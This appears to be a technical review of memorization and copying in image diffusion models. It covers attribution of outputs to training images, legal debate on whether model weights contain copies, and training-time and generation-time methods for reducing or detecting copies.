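G(σ) = (L_val(σ) − L_train(σ)) / L_train(σ)

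L_train and L_val are the average squared errors on noisy training images and on noisy images not used in training. A relative gap of 0.5 means that the error on unseen images is 50% larger than the error on training images. On ImageNet and two CIFAR datasets, the gap was concentrated at middle noise levels. It grew with training time and model size, and it was smaller for larger datasets.

To explain the gap, they analyse a denoiser with a built-in error of size δ. It is the optimal denoiser for training images that have already been blurred by noise with standard deviation δ:

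D_δ(x; σ) = (δ²x + σ²D(x; s)) / s², where s² = σ² + δ²

D is the exact optimal denoiser. If the two training images are single pixels with values −1 and +1, D maps a noisy value of 0.5 at σ = 0.2 to 1.00, which is a training image. With δ = 0.5 the estimate is 0.56, so the pixel barely moves. A larger error weakens the pull towards individual training images and narrows the gap. Longer training reduces the error, which strengthens the pull again.

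The denoising error cannot be measured during generation, because a half-finished picture has no correct clean version to compare it with. Kaiser and Kollmann therefore take the model's estimate of the clean image at each step and, within the same class, find the 20 training images and the 20 unseen images most similar to it. They measure similarity with DINOv2, a general-purpose image-recognition network. The relative train-affinity is the estimate's average similarity to those training images minus its average similarity to those unseen images.

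For a model that generates 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures, this difference was positive and largest near the end of generation, and it increased with training time and model size. Similarity to the unseen images did not fall, however, and it rose with longer training. The pictures became more like real images in general, with a slightly larger increase for the training images. An average over 20 neighbours can shift in this way without any output being a near-copy of one of them.

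The comparison is fair only if the two reference sets are equally large and varied, since a larger set contains closer neighbours by chance. Kaiser and Kollmann acknowledge that their result may depend on how these sets are built, and leave open how the affinity relates to copying or privacy leaks. They also cite a concurrent study by Garnier-Brun and colleagues, *Biased generalization in diffusion models*, in which outputs moved closer to the training data while the test loss was still falling. If this is common, stopping training when the test loss starts to rise does not remove all dependence on the particular training images.

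### Switching off one training image

*Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (Dai and Gifford, 2026) uses a causal test for whether a training image influenced an output. The output is attributable to the image if the model would have produced something different without that image. Similarity cannot establish influence, because two pictures can be alike by coincidence.

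The direct way to find out how one image influenced a model's output is to retrain the model without that image. Doing this for each of 50,000 images would take 50,000 training runs. Dai and Gifford avoid retraining by using a diffusion ensemble, a generator that averages the estimates of several denoisers, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove an image's influence, they drop every denoiser that trained on it.

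This only works if dropping those denoisers does not also remove other images. With four denoisers, there are six possible pairs, so up to six images can each be assigned a different pair. Dropping the pair trained on image A leaves two denoisers, and every other image was used to train at least one of them, because no other image has the same pair. The number of combinations grows quickly. With twenty denoisers and ten assigned to each image, 184,756 images can each have a different combination.

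Dai and Gifford generate a picture with the full ensemble, then generate it again from the same noise and prompt with each training image removed in turn. The picture's counterfactual radius is the largest change that any one removal causes. A small radius means that no single training image changed the picture much.

They trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images from seven datasets. The average radius fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. The fit was closer for pixel distance (R² = 0.85) than for OpenCLIP distance, which compares image content (R² = 0.59). The radius also fell with training set size when they removed all photographs of one person at a time, or all works by one artist. They call this decline attribution decay.

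In one of their examples, an ensemble trained on 1,336 artworks generated a picture whose nearest training image was *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing Campin's works changed the picture significantly. In another, an ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a picture closest to a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's works left it largely unchanged.

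Several other explanations for the decay were possible, and Dai and Gifford tested the main ones:

| Possible explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The ensemble design causes it | Retrain ordinary models from scratch on 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, leaving out one image each time (1,282 models in all) |
| One image is a smaller share of a larger dataset | Divide the data into 96 groups at every dataset size and remove one group at a time |
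| Images in small datasets get more passes | Use the same number of passes for 10,627 and 162,770 face photographs |
| It occurs only without captions | Train on 712 to 162,770 face photographs with text prompts |

The radius fell significantly in all four tests. The evidence is weaker for artists than for single images and people because it comes from only two ensembles. These were trained on different collections of art, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of dataset size.

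The radius can fall without reaching zero. To see whether some outputs depend on no single training image, the team trained an ensemble on handwritten digits with only black and white pixels. Of 3,731 outputs, 14 stayed exactly the same whichever training image they removed.

The ensembles also show that the most similar training image is an unreliable guide to an output's source. If that image was responsible for the output, removing it from training should produce a picture that resembles it less. Dai and Gifford calculated the rate of false attributions by counting how often the image remained the closest match after its removal, and dividing this by how often it remained the closest match after they removed a random other image. For example, if the two rates were 60 and 80 percent, about 75 percent of the attributions would be false. The false attribution rate rose with the size of the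 training set.

### Large models and duplicated images

Dai and Gifford conclude that attributing an output to one image, person or artist is practically impossible for current image generators. This is a large extrapolation, because their largest training set is about 12,000 times smaller than the two billion images used to train Stable Diffusion. The conclusion is probably right for a typical output, since the results of every test were consistent with it. But large models rarely copy, and an average over at most 100 outputs per ensemble is a poor measure of rare events. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that large models can still produce attributable outputs, including near-copies of training images.

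An ensemble could also copy less than one large network trained on all the data, because averaging several denoisers may weaken whatever one of them has stored. Attribution decay also occurred in the retrained models, which are ordinary networks, but these were trained on at most 1,024 small images of digits.

Duplicated images are a more serious problem for the test. Suppose a training set contains 100 copies of a photograph and the model reproduces it. Removing one copy hardly changes the photograph's weight in the empirical score, so the model would almost certainly still reproduce it. The test would therefore not attribute the output to any single file, even though the output is a perfect copy of every one.

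The remedy is to remove all 100 files together, which the method allows because a unit can be any group of images, but someone first has to find the duplicates. Dai and Gifford suspect that attribution decays because training sets are redundant, so other images supply whatever the removed one contributed. If they are right, removing duplicates would reduce copying but could make outputs more attributable.

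Looser forms of repetition have the same effect. In a column for The Art Newspaper, *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Yavuz (2026) asks whether a model could still imitate David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* if its developers had removed all of Hockney's work. Dai calls such cases speculative but says it could if the data still contained traces of the painting, such as parodies or glimpses of it in other pictures. The model would then have learned Hockney's composition from other people's versions of it. Even if the model did not need the original file, the composition could still owe something to Hockney. Dai finds it ironic that, if training is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

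Removing larger groups of images may be more informative. *GUDA*, an ICML paper, estimates the influence of a group of training images, such as those in one artistic style. It takes an ordinary trained model and trains it briefly to approximate one trained without that group. This is less exact than dropping parts of an ensemble, but it doesn't require a specially built generator.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

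Copyright questions arise about both the pictures a model produces and the model itself. An output can infringe if it is substantially similar to a protected work, a looser standard than the near-identity that Carlini and colleagues required. Copying part of a work is enough if that part contains more than a trivial amount of protected expression. Template copies and copied objects can therefore infringe, but a 3-by-3 patch is far too small to do so.

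The model itself is a harder case, because its weights (the trained parameters) do not look like pictures. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, propose a definition of memorization for lawyers. A model has memorized a piece of training data if

1. it is possible to reconstruct from the model
2. a near-exact copy
3. of a substantial portion
4. of that specific piece of training data.

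They distinguish memorization from extraction, in which a user deliberately makes the model produce the copy, and from regurgitation, in which the copy appears regardless of what the user intended. Both happen during generation, whereas memorization happens during training. In their view, a model that has memorized a work is a copy of that work under copyright law, even if nobody ever prompts it for the work. This does not make the model a copy of everything in its training set, because much of what a model learns is not memorization.

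By this definition, a template copy probably counts as memorization of the shop's photograph, because it reproduces most of that photograph. A copied logo is harder to classify. It may reproduce only a small part of the training image, but it reproduces the whole logo, which can be a work of its own.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, reach a narrower conclusion about American law. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, stably enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it for more than a transitory time. They expect courts to find a copy only where the work can be extracted with relatively little effort.

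Their examples come from language models. Given a short passage from the first Harry Potter book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generates nearly the entire book, and it does so every time if the program always selects the most likely text. They think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of the book. The same procedure produces nothing recognizable from the novel *Sandman Slim*, although Meta trained the model on it, so the model probably contains no copy of that book in the legal sense.

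Some works fall in between, appearing only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. Lemley and Cooper compare what the model stores in such cases to ingredients that have to be combined in the right way. They argue that if one output in 1,000 counted as already stored in the model, the other 999 would have to count too, as would every other output the model could produce. They also give the main objection to this argument, which is that the memorized output is clearly different because it might have a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the others has a probability of one in 100 million.

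The objection is strong for images, because a model generates a memorized photograph repeatedly from different starting noise. Carlini and colleagues set a threshold of 10 nearly identical pictures in 500 attempts, or one in 50. A user could make 50 attempts quickly, so many of these photographs would probably count as easy to extract.

Cooper co-wrote both papers, which differ mainly on works that are hard to extract. Under the 2024 definition, such a work is memorized and the model is a copy of it. Under the 2026 analysis, the work is still memorized in the technical sense, but the model probably contains no legal copy of it. Lemley has represented defendants in several of the relevant lawsuits, including one against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, but had no clients in July 2026.

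In *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026) deny that extracting a work from a model proves that the model's weights contain a copy. As Lemley and Cooper report their argument, extraction depends too much on the prompt and on prior knowledge to be proof. Haviv and colleagues compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where a separate program must interpret the signals before a recognizable image appears. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate program, because the model under study generates the work itself.

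For images, a rough count of the information supports the reply. A caption of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 holds at most about 40 bytes, while a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels takes up tens of thousands of bytes even after compression. The starting noise cannot supply the rest, since different noise leads to the same photograph. Nearly all the detail must therefore come from the weights. This does not settle whether the law should call that information a copy.

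### What courts have decided

In November 2025, courts in England and Germany reached opposite conclusions about whether a model contains copies of its training data. The table is based on Lemley and Cooper's account of these decisions and two earlier American ones.

| Case | Court | Type of model | Ruling on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getty Images v Stability AI | High Court, England, 2025 | Images | Stable Diffusion is not an infringing copy of Getty's images |
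| GEMA v OpenAI | Munich Regional Court, 2025 | Text | The model behind ChatGPT contains copies of song lyrics |
| Andersen v Stability AI | Federal court, California, 2023 | Images | Claim that the model is a derivative work dismissed |
| Kadrey v Meta | Federal court, California, 2023 | Text | Claim that the model is a derivative work dismissed |

The German case concerned lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, and the court held that memorizing them created a copy under European Union law. That ruling was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote. The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the English court considered a different kind of model and different evidence.

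The English judgment includes the statements that the weights do not directly store the pixel values of the training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on the weights. Both are accurate for a typical training image. But a JPEG file doesn't directly store pixel values either, and it is still a copy of the photograph. The second statement is wrong for an image that occurs hundreds of times in the training set, and Stable Diffusion is most likely to reproduce images of this kind.

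Arguments from the size of the model have the same weakness, because a model far too small to hold its training set can still have ample room for a few hundred photographs. The artists suing in the Andersen case quote Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's former chief executive, who said in 2022 that the company had squeezed 100 terabytes of images into a file of two to four gigabytes. With two billion images, that is at most two bytes per image, so the model cannot contain them all. The same figures imply that the original images averaged 50 kilobytes. At that size, the roughly one hundred images that Carlini and colleagues extracted would take up about five megabytes, or around 0.1 percent of a four-gigabyte file.

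When Lemley and Cooper's article appeared, American courts had not yet ruled on whether a model contains copies of memorized works. The plaintiffs in the two California cases argued more broadly that a model is a derivative work of everything it trained on. Courts have rejected this because a derivative work must itself be substantially similar to the original, and training alone does not show such similarity. The US Copyright Office takes a stricter view than Lemley and Cooper. It reasons that weights are fixed in a tangible medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy.

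Attribution decay may affect what plaintiffs can prove about outputs. Dai and Gifford suggest that it undermines proof of access, meaning that the defendant had the work available to copy. This seems too strong where the training list includes the work, since the developer had it. Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, argues more narrowly in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) that reliable attribution would have shown whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence, and that courts will need other methods without it.

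If a model contains a copy of a work, making the model infringes copyright unless a defence applies, even if the copy never appears in an output. Each copy of the weights is then another copy of the work. Lemley and Cooper point out that this exposes developers who publish their weights, as Stability AI did, to more liability than companies that keep theirs private. They see no good policy reason for the difference. Courts could also order the model destroyed.

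Two defences could still protect the developer. A court might treat a copy that users can hardly ever retrieve as too trivial to count, though this would extend existing law. It might also find that the copy is fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses. Two federal courts in California have held that training language models on books is fair use, and Lemley and Cooper think much of that reasoning would also cover a memorized work that the model never outputs. They would prefer a rule based only on whether the outputs infringe, regardless of what the weights contain.

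## Preventing copying before and during training

A model cannot reproduce a training image it never memorized. To prevent memorization, developers have to change the training images, their captions or the training procedure. Most of these measures address only one cause of copying, and none has completely stopped copying in a large text-to-image model.

### Removing duplicates

Removing duplicates addresses the best-documented cause of copying in large models, but duplicates are hard to find. A search for identical files misses copies that were resized or saved again. Comparing pixels would catch more, but Stable Diffusion's 160 million curated images form about 13 quadrillion pairs, and each image has 786,432 pixel values. Nasr and colleagues therefore compared the 512 numbers that CLIP computes for each image, which made the search more than 1,500 times as efficient.

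Somepalli and colleagues recommend SSCD for the same job and advise developers to collapse each group of linked images. Linking can put images that look different in the same group, because A and C end up together if both resemble B. Some repetition is also acceptable, as with famous paintings or the Eiffel Tower, so a person may have to review some of the groups.

OpenAI removed duplicates before training DALL·E 2 in 2022. Stable Diffusion 2's developers did the same, and whole-image copies nearly disappeared, but about half of the copied templates remained. A looser filter would catch more templates, but it would also discard pictures that differ in an important detail, such as the print on a T-shirt. Removing duplicates also does not prevent the copying of an image that occurs once and has a specific caption.

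### Varying the captions

A developer can keep the images and change their captions, which weakens the link between each caption and its image. Somepalli and colleagues tested five ways of doing this while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 LAION images. The table gives the similarity score that only 5 percent of outputs exceed.

| Change to the captions during training | No repetition | Image and caption repeated |
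|---|---|---|
| None | 0.638 | 0.663 |
| 20 new BLIP captions per image, plus the original, drawn at random | 0.420 | 0.470 |
| Random noise added to the encoded caption | 0.560 | 0.598 |
| Caption sometimes replaced by random words | 0.565 | 0.580 |
| A word of the caption repeated at a random place | 0.614 | 0.644 |
| Random words inserted or substituted | 0.638 | 0.669 |

Using multiple captions worked best by a wide margin. Its score of 0.420 means that fewer than 5 percent of outputs reached the usual copy threshold of 0.5, whereas without it more than 5 percent exceeded 0.6. Inserting random words did not reduce copying, presumably because most of the original caption remained and could still identify the image.

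Somepalli and colleagues report that these changes had little effect on image quality or on how well pictures matched their prompts. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, found a clearer loss of image quality when they tested corrupted caption encodings in a similar experiment. The score fell from 0.649 to 0.573, but the FID rose from 18.2 to 20.6. They also tested a training method from *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models*, which makes the model give more weight to the visual content. The score fell to 0.300, but the FID was 21.4 and pictures matched their prompts slightly less well.

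Writing 20 captions for each of two billion images would take 40 billion captions. To reduce this work, Somepalli and colleagues suggest searching for duplicates with a loose threshold and rewriting only the matches' captions. An image matched by mistake then gets a new caption instead of being removed. This might also help with templates, although the experiments did not test that.

Random changes to a caption can make it describe the picture less well. Chen, Vice and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation*, try to avoid this by taking the variation from the image itself. An object detector finds the main objects and assigns each to one of nine positions. Templates then add this information to the original caption, for example "with a dog in the top-left". CLIP measures how well each variant v matches the image, and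 training draws one variant at a time with probability

π(v) = S_v^γ / (sum of S_u^γ over all variants u)

where S_v is the CLIP similarity and γ controls how strongly the choice favours good matches. If two variants have similarities of 0.3 and 0.2, the better one has a probability of 60 percent at γ = 1 and 84 percent at γ = 4.

The resulting model had a copy rate of 2.6, against 3.2 to 7.4 for three other models, and its FID of 8.1 was close to the best of them. But its CLIP score, which measures the match between picture and prompt, was 23.1, against 27.8 to 33.2 for the others. The evidence for less copying is weak. Chen and colleagues compared different models instead of training one model with and without the new captions. They also counted copies with their own detector, which they calibrated on a set with only about 25 near-exact copies. Every variant also contains the original caption,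 so a distinctive name or title still identifies its image.

### Stopping early

Diffusion models start copying training images after they can already generate good ones, so a developer can stop training in between. To decide when to stop, the developer can watch for a gap opening between the training loss and the loss on held-out images. The developer can also generate a few thousand images at each checkpoint and search them for near-copies of training images. FID is not a substitute for either check.

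In Somepalli and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, the similarity score and the FID both rose with longer training, so stopping earlier would have lowered similarity without worsening the FID. Early stopping works less well for images that occur many times in the training set. With 32,768 faces, Bonnaire and colleagues' network would start copying at about 9.8 million steps, but it could reproduce an image that occurs 100 times after only 98,000. The network needed about 100,000 steps to make good pictures, so stopping before it could copy the repeated image would be too early.

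Averages would miss a copy like this, so a developer could monitor the most repeated images. At every checkpoint, the developer would generate ten pictures from the caption of each of the 1,000 largest groups of duplicates, 10,000 pictures in total, and compare them with that group's image. If the model starts to reproduce one of these images, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, remove the image's duplicates and resume training, without ending training for all the other images.

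### Limiting the network

A smaller network has less room to store images, but the right size depends on the dataset. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* tests this on artificial data from eight clusters. With 10,000 training points, wider networks learned the source distribution better, and strong weight decay made results worse. With 3,200 points, wide networks and networks with little weight decay copied heavily and matched the source distribution much less closely.

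For a web-scale generator, this is a blunt remedy, because limiting the network's size protects rare images before repeated ones.

The same paper proposes removing parts of a network after training. Ye and colleagues trained a diffusion transformer on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. They scored each attention head (a unit through which different parts of an image affect each other) by its contribution, with extra weight on low noise levels. They then removed the lowest-scoring 20 percent of heads and fine-tuned the rest.

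| Network | Copies | FID | Recall (variety) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 15.5 | 0.08 |
| Least important heads removed | 68.6% | 15.1 | 0.12 |
| Random heads removed | 66.9% | 17.1 | 0.09 |

Removing random heads reduced copying slightly more than removing carefully chosen ones, so the careful choice preserved image quality but did not specifically target memorization. In both cases, about two thirds of the outputs were still copies. This may be partly because of the focus on low noise, since the middle noise levels matter most for copying.

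Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, randomly change the weights of a trained network to produce new generators. They draw the new weights from a bell curve centred on the trained ones, which is wide in directions where the loss barely changes and narrow where it rises steeply. A straight step away from the centre can still reach weights with a high loss, so they follow a curved path along the loss surface, which tends to stay where the loss is low.

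On a one-dimensional problem with two training points, both kinds of step reduced copying. Straight steps reduced it more but matched the source less well. The image experiment was only a proof of concept. Gegenfurtner and colleagues changed the first layer of a network trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Changes in the flattest direction barely altered the generated pictures. Changes in the steepest direction altered them a lot, but three different starting points led to the same deer. The researchers acknowledge that their generated images still closely resemble training images with unstructured noise added.

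### Training on noisy images

Ambient diffusion trains a network on deliberately corrupted images. Training only on these images reduces copying but makes the generated images worse, because the corrupted images lack fine detail. Shah and colleagues therefore use corrupted images only at high noise levels and clean ones at low noise levels.

They first choose a dividing noise level σₙ and make one noisy version yₙ of every training image at that level. Below σₙ, training proceeds as usual with the clean images. Above it, the network sees only yₙ with further noise added. If x is the result at noise level σ, the loss is, leaving out the scaling of pixel values,

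loss = average of ‖(1 − r) · D(x; σ) + r · x − yₙ‖², where r = σₙ² / σ²

The best guess at the partly noisy version yₙ lies between the clean estimate D and the current image x. For example, when σₙ = 1 and σ = 2, it is three quarters of D plus one quarter of x. The network therefore learns to estimate clean images at these noise levels without training on any. With unlimited data, it would learn the same denoiser as in ordinary training.

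The method makes each noisy version once and reuses it throughout training. Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 0.5 and a noisy value of 0.9. Ordinary training pairs the image with thousands of noise draws, which average out to reveal the 0.5. With a single draw, the high-noise part of training uses only the 0.9. Noise is also hard to memorize because it has no pattern that a network could store compactly.

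Shah and colleagues chose σₙ so that image quality was about the same as with ordinary training, then compared the two methods. The table shows the share of outputs that scored above their strictest similarity threshold. They interpret these outputs as exact copies.

| Training images | Copies, ordinary | Copies, ambient | FID, ordinary | FID, ambient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 300 | 56.6% | 9.6% | 25.1 | 23.9 |
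| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 43.4% | 26.3% | 10.5 | 10.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 3,000 | 0.08% | 0.06% | 14.7 | 14.3 |
| Faces, 300 | 47.9% | 29.9% | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Faces, 1,000 | 33.9% | 7.5% | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Faces, 3,000 | 0.46% | 0.42% | 6.4 | 6.5 |

Less copying came with equal or better image quality on very small datasets, and the benefit shrank as the datasets grew. Training on noisy images alone further reduced copying of the 300 faces, to 10.6 percent, but raised the FID to 27.9.

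With 300 faces, dividing levels σₙ between 0.4 and 4 gave the best results. If σₙ is too low, nearly all training reverts to ordinary training. If it is too high, the network trains on clean images at the middle noise levels too.

This explanation is incomplete, because a perfectly trained high-noise part would produce one of the stored noisy images. At most of the useful noise levels for dividing the two parts, that image is still much closer to its original than to any other training image, so a perfectly trained low-noise part would then recover the original. The method works only because real networks are not perfectly trained. Shah and colleagues only conjecture the method's effect on copying and offer no privacy guarantee.

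Shah and colleagues also address whether good image quality requires memorization. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman had shown that an accurate classifier may have to memorize rare examples, because the training set may contain only one picture of a given kind. They adapt this argument to denoising and find that it applies at low noise. At high noise, different kinds of image blend together, so a single example matters less. Some memorization of detail may therefore be useful, but memorizing an image's layout should not be.

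Ambient diffusion reduced copying only slightly in text-to-image models. In the fine-tuning experiment on 10,000 LAION images, it lowered the similarity score from 0.649 to 0.636, because the captions still identified the images. Adding it to the stronger caption method lowered that method's score from 0.300 to 0.267.

### Differential privacy

All of the measures above can reduce copying on average without ruling it out for any particular image. Differential privacy limits the effect of every single image on the trained model. Let T(D) be the model that a training procedure with random steps produces from dataset D, and let D′ be a dataset that differs from D by one image. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

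Pr[T(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) in S]

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. At ε = 0.1, one image changes the probability of any result by at most about 11 percent. At ε = 5, it can change it by a factor of 148. A common looser version adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers the model's weights, so it holds however many prompts a user tries. But it applies to one training example at a time. For 100 copies of the same photograph, the bound weakens to a factor of e^(100ε), which is about 22,000 even at ε = 0.1. The protection therefore depends on removing duplicates before training.

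Differentially private training usually limits how far any single image can move the parameters in a training step, then adds random noise to the step. This weakens what the network learns from every image, including the harmless ones. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues concluded that existing privacy techniques did not offer an acceptable balance between privacy and usefulness. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) is more optimistic about small tasks, such as fine-tuning an existing model, and argues that tens of thousands of training examples can be enough for good results even with differential privacy. The paper is theoretical and does not measure image quality.

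### Near access-freeness

Copyright law does not require this much secrecy, since a model may learn ideas and styles from a work as long as its outputs do not copy the work's expression. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, therefore propose a condition on outputs alone. For each copyrighted work C, they compare the model p with a "safe" model that never had access to C. The model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

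log₂(p(y | x) / safe_C(y | x)) ≤ k

The probability that p produces something similar to C is then at most 2ᵏ times the probability that the safe model does so by coincidence. If the safe model's probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and k is 10, the probability for p is at most 2⁻⁹⁰.

Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the dataset into two halves, with each work in only one of them, and train a model on each half, q₁ and q₂. For any given work, one of the two is safe. The combined model is

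p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each model produces a memorized photograph from its own half in 50 percent of cases and otherwise behaves like the other. Neither photograph has any probability under both models, so the combined model never produces either, and k is 1. If copies of a work occur in m training examples, a guaranteed split can need m + 1 parts, so duplicates make this method expensive too.

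Computing the minimum over all possible images is impractical for a diffusion model, so a second algorithm generates an image with a model trained on all the data and rejects it if that model's probability is more than 2ᵏ times that of q₁ or q₂, repeating until an image passes. Vyas and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 after adding many copies of two extra pictures, which made up about 2 percent of the training set. With k = 500, it rejected 3.5 percent of the images, and none of 2,000 accepted outputs was a copy of either picture. The remaining distribution can differ from the original by at most 3.5 percent in total probability, so the loss in image quality was small. The added computation was more substantial, because the method needs three trained models to generate and check an image.

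Vyas and colleagues argue that the guarantee is useful even with a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, because a typical CIFAR-10 image has a probability of only about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰, so the bound for reproducing one exactly is still tiny. This calculation does not cover near-copies, which are much more numerous than exact copies.

The guarantee also does not cover the model's weights, so a near access-free model can contain its entire training set as long as it does not output those images. If a court treats memorized images in the weights as copies, this method offers no defence.

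### Objections and a cleaner guarantee

Cohen proves that a near access-free model can still reproduce its training data word for word or pixel for pixel. One proof uses many prompts, because the definition allows each answer to leak up to k bits but doesn't limit the total. At one bit per answer, extracting a 50-kilobyte photograph would take at least 400,000 prompts.

The other proof needs only one prompt, which describes the ideas of a work without using its protected expression. Suppose q₁ trained on the work and always returns it for this prompt, while q₂ returns it once in a billion times. The work is then the only output that both models can produce, so the combined model always returns it. The theorem still holds, but k for this prompt is about 30, which allows the combined model to return the work about a billion times as often as q₂ does. Cohen's training algorithm is artificial,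 but a text-to-image model comes closer to this case the more reliably it returns one image for a unique caption. With the rejection method, such a prompt can make the program reject images forever.

Other objections are legal. Cohen considers the sharpest to be from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, who point out that copying a work is still infringement even if one could have copied it from somewhere else. Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that copyright cannot be reduced to privacy. Mathematical conditions of this kind are too strict about public-domain works and fair use, and too lenient when many training examples contain the same protected expression. Cohen agrees with these points but replies that nobody proposes to replace copyright law with a formula, and that a condition strong enough to prevent infringement is useful even if it forbids too much.

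Cohen's alternative protects careful users. It asks how likely a user would be to copy a work if the model had trained without that work and everything derived from it. If this probability is at most β for every work, and training is ε-differentially private, the risk of copying any work with the real model is at most about

(e^ε · N + 1) · β

where N is the number of copyrighted works to which the training data give access. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, keeping the risk below 10 percent requires a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve between one in a million and one in a billion, so the guarantee is barely useful at this size. With ε = 1 and 10,000 works, a β of one in a billion would keep the risk below 3 in 100,000.

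The guarantee also requires that at most one training example derive from any copyrighted work. Cohen calls a dataset that meets this condition a golden dataset. It may contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both, even if the developer has a licence for each. Ordinary duplicate removal cannot ensure this, because a parody may look quite different from the original. Cohen thinks golden datasets of tens of thousands of items are feasible but expensive, and that building one large enough to train a general image generator from scratch is hopeless.

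Users cannot prove how careful they were, so Cohen suggests a simpler rule under which the company that provides the model is liable for a copied work if that work appeared too often in the training data. Experts can check this by examining the dataset.

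## Detecting and avoiding copies during generation

A company that offers an image generator often builds on someone else's model, so it cannot change the training images or captions. It can still monitor each picture as it forms and intervene when the model seems about to copy a training image. Most research on this uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 and Webster's list of 500 prompts that make that model reproduce training images.

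### The same picture from different noise

A memorized prompt gives nearly the same picture for every random seed, the number that determines the starting noise, while an ordinary prompt gives a different picture for each. This happens because the best estimate for a unique caption is its training image, whatever the noise. Kim and No measured the effect with LPIPS, a score of how different two pictures look, where 0 means identical. Pictures from different seeds differed by 0.04 when the prompt led to exact copies, and by 0.67 after Kim and No suppressed the copying.

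A provider can therefore generate several pictures and compare them. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* reports a test on the 500 memorized prompts and 2,000 others, with 32 pictures per prompt. Comparing the pictures by SSCD similarity identified 53 percent of the memorized prompts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. Comparing them by pixel distance identified 27 percent of the memorized prompts. Both methods took about 80 seconds for the 32 pictures.

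Template copies can differ in colour or in the print on a T-shirt, so a pixel comparison doesn't match them. Occasional copies are also easy to miss. If a prompt produces a copy once in 50 attempts, only about one in 430 sets of four pictures contains two copies. The test can also raise false alarms, because a model can produce nearly identical pictures that are new, as Kim and Lee's networks did when given a detailed input.

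### How strongly the prompt changes the prediction

*Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* proposes a faster test. Classifier-free guidance already requires two noise predictions at each step, one with the caption and one without. The test measures the size of the difference between them:

d = average over steps of ‖ε(x, caption) − ε(x, no caption)‖

Here ε is the predicted noise and x is the current noisy image. A value of d above a chosen threshold suggests a copy.

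Early in generation, an ordinary caption shifts the prediction from the average training image to an average of many matching images, while a memorized caption shifts it to a single image. Suppose a pixel averages 0 over the whole dataset and 0.1 over the images that match an ordinary caption, but is 0.5 in the memorized image. The memorized caption then changes the prediction for that pixel five times as much as the ordinary caption does.

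With one picture and only the first denoising step, this test caught 76 percent of the memorized prompts in 0.2 seconds, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. With four pictures and ten steps, it caught 98 percent. Many alarms would still be false in ordinary use, because copies are rare. If 12 in every 1,000 prompts led to a copy, the test would flag about 12 prompts correctly and 10 wrongly.

The test did much worse in a later study, *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (Joo, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Applied to the first step with 5 percent false alarms allowed, it flagged only 58 percent of the 500 prompts. Some prompts on the list do not reliably produce copies, but this cannot fully explain the result, because the test still found only about 55 percent of the cases where similarity to the training image exceeded 0.5. Template copies also tend to give a smaller d than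 exact copies, since part of the picture can still vary.

### Attention, sharpness and broken pictures

Once a model has linked a caption to one image, a few distinctive positions in the encoded prompt can be enough to make it reproduce that image. A detector by Ren and colleagues therefore measures how evenly cross-attention spreads over the positions. But the pattern depends on the model and the kind of copy, and the end marker does not always stand out. Uneven attention is also a poor substitute for measuring d, the difference between the two predictions. In Joo and colleagues' tests, when attention spread more evenly over the prompt's words, d was slightly larger for memorized prompts but smaller for ordinary ones.

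Another sign of copying is a sharp peak in the probability distribution. A memorized image sits on a narrow peak, so a small change makes it much less probable. If a caption has only one target, the score changes by 1/σ² for each unit of change in a pixel, where σ is the noise level. If the caption allows pictures that vary with standard deviation s, the score changes by 1/(s² + σ²). With s = 0.5, these values are 100 and 3.8 at σ = 0.1, but nearly equal at σ = 10. By these formulas, sharpness is a weak sign at the start of generation, when noise is high and a warning would be most useful. A detector by Jeon and colleagues still works early, partly because it combines sharpness with the difference that the caption makes. A sharp peak also doesn't prove copying, since some prompts, such as one for the Japanese flag, leave little room for variation.

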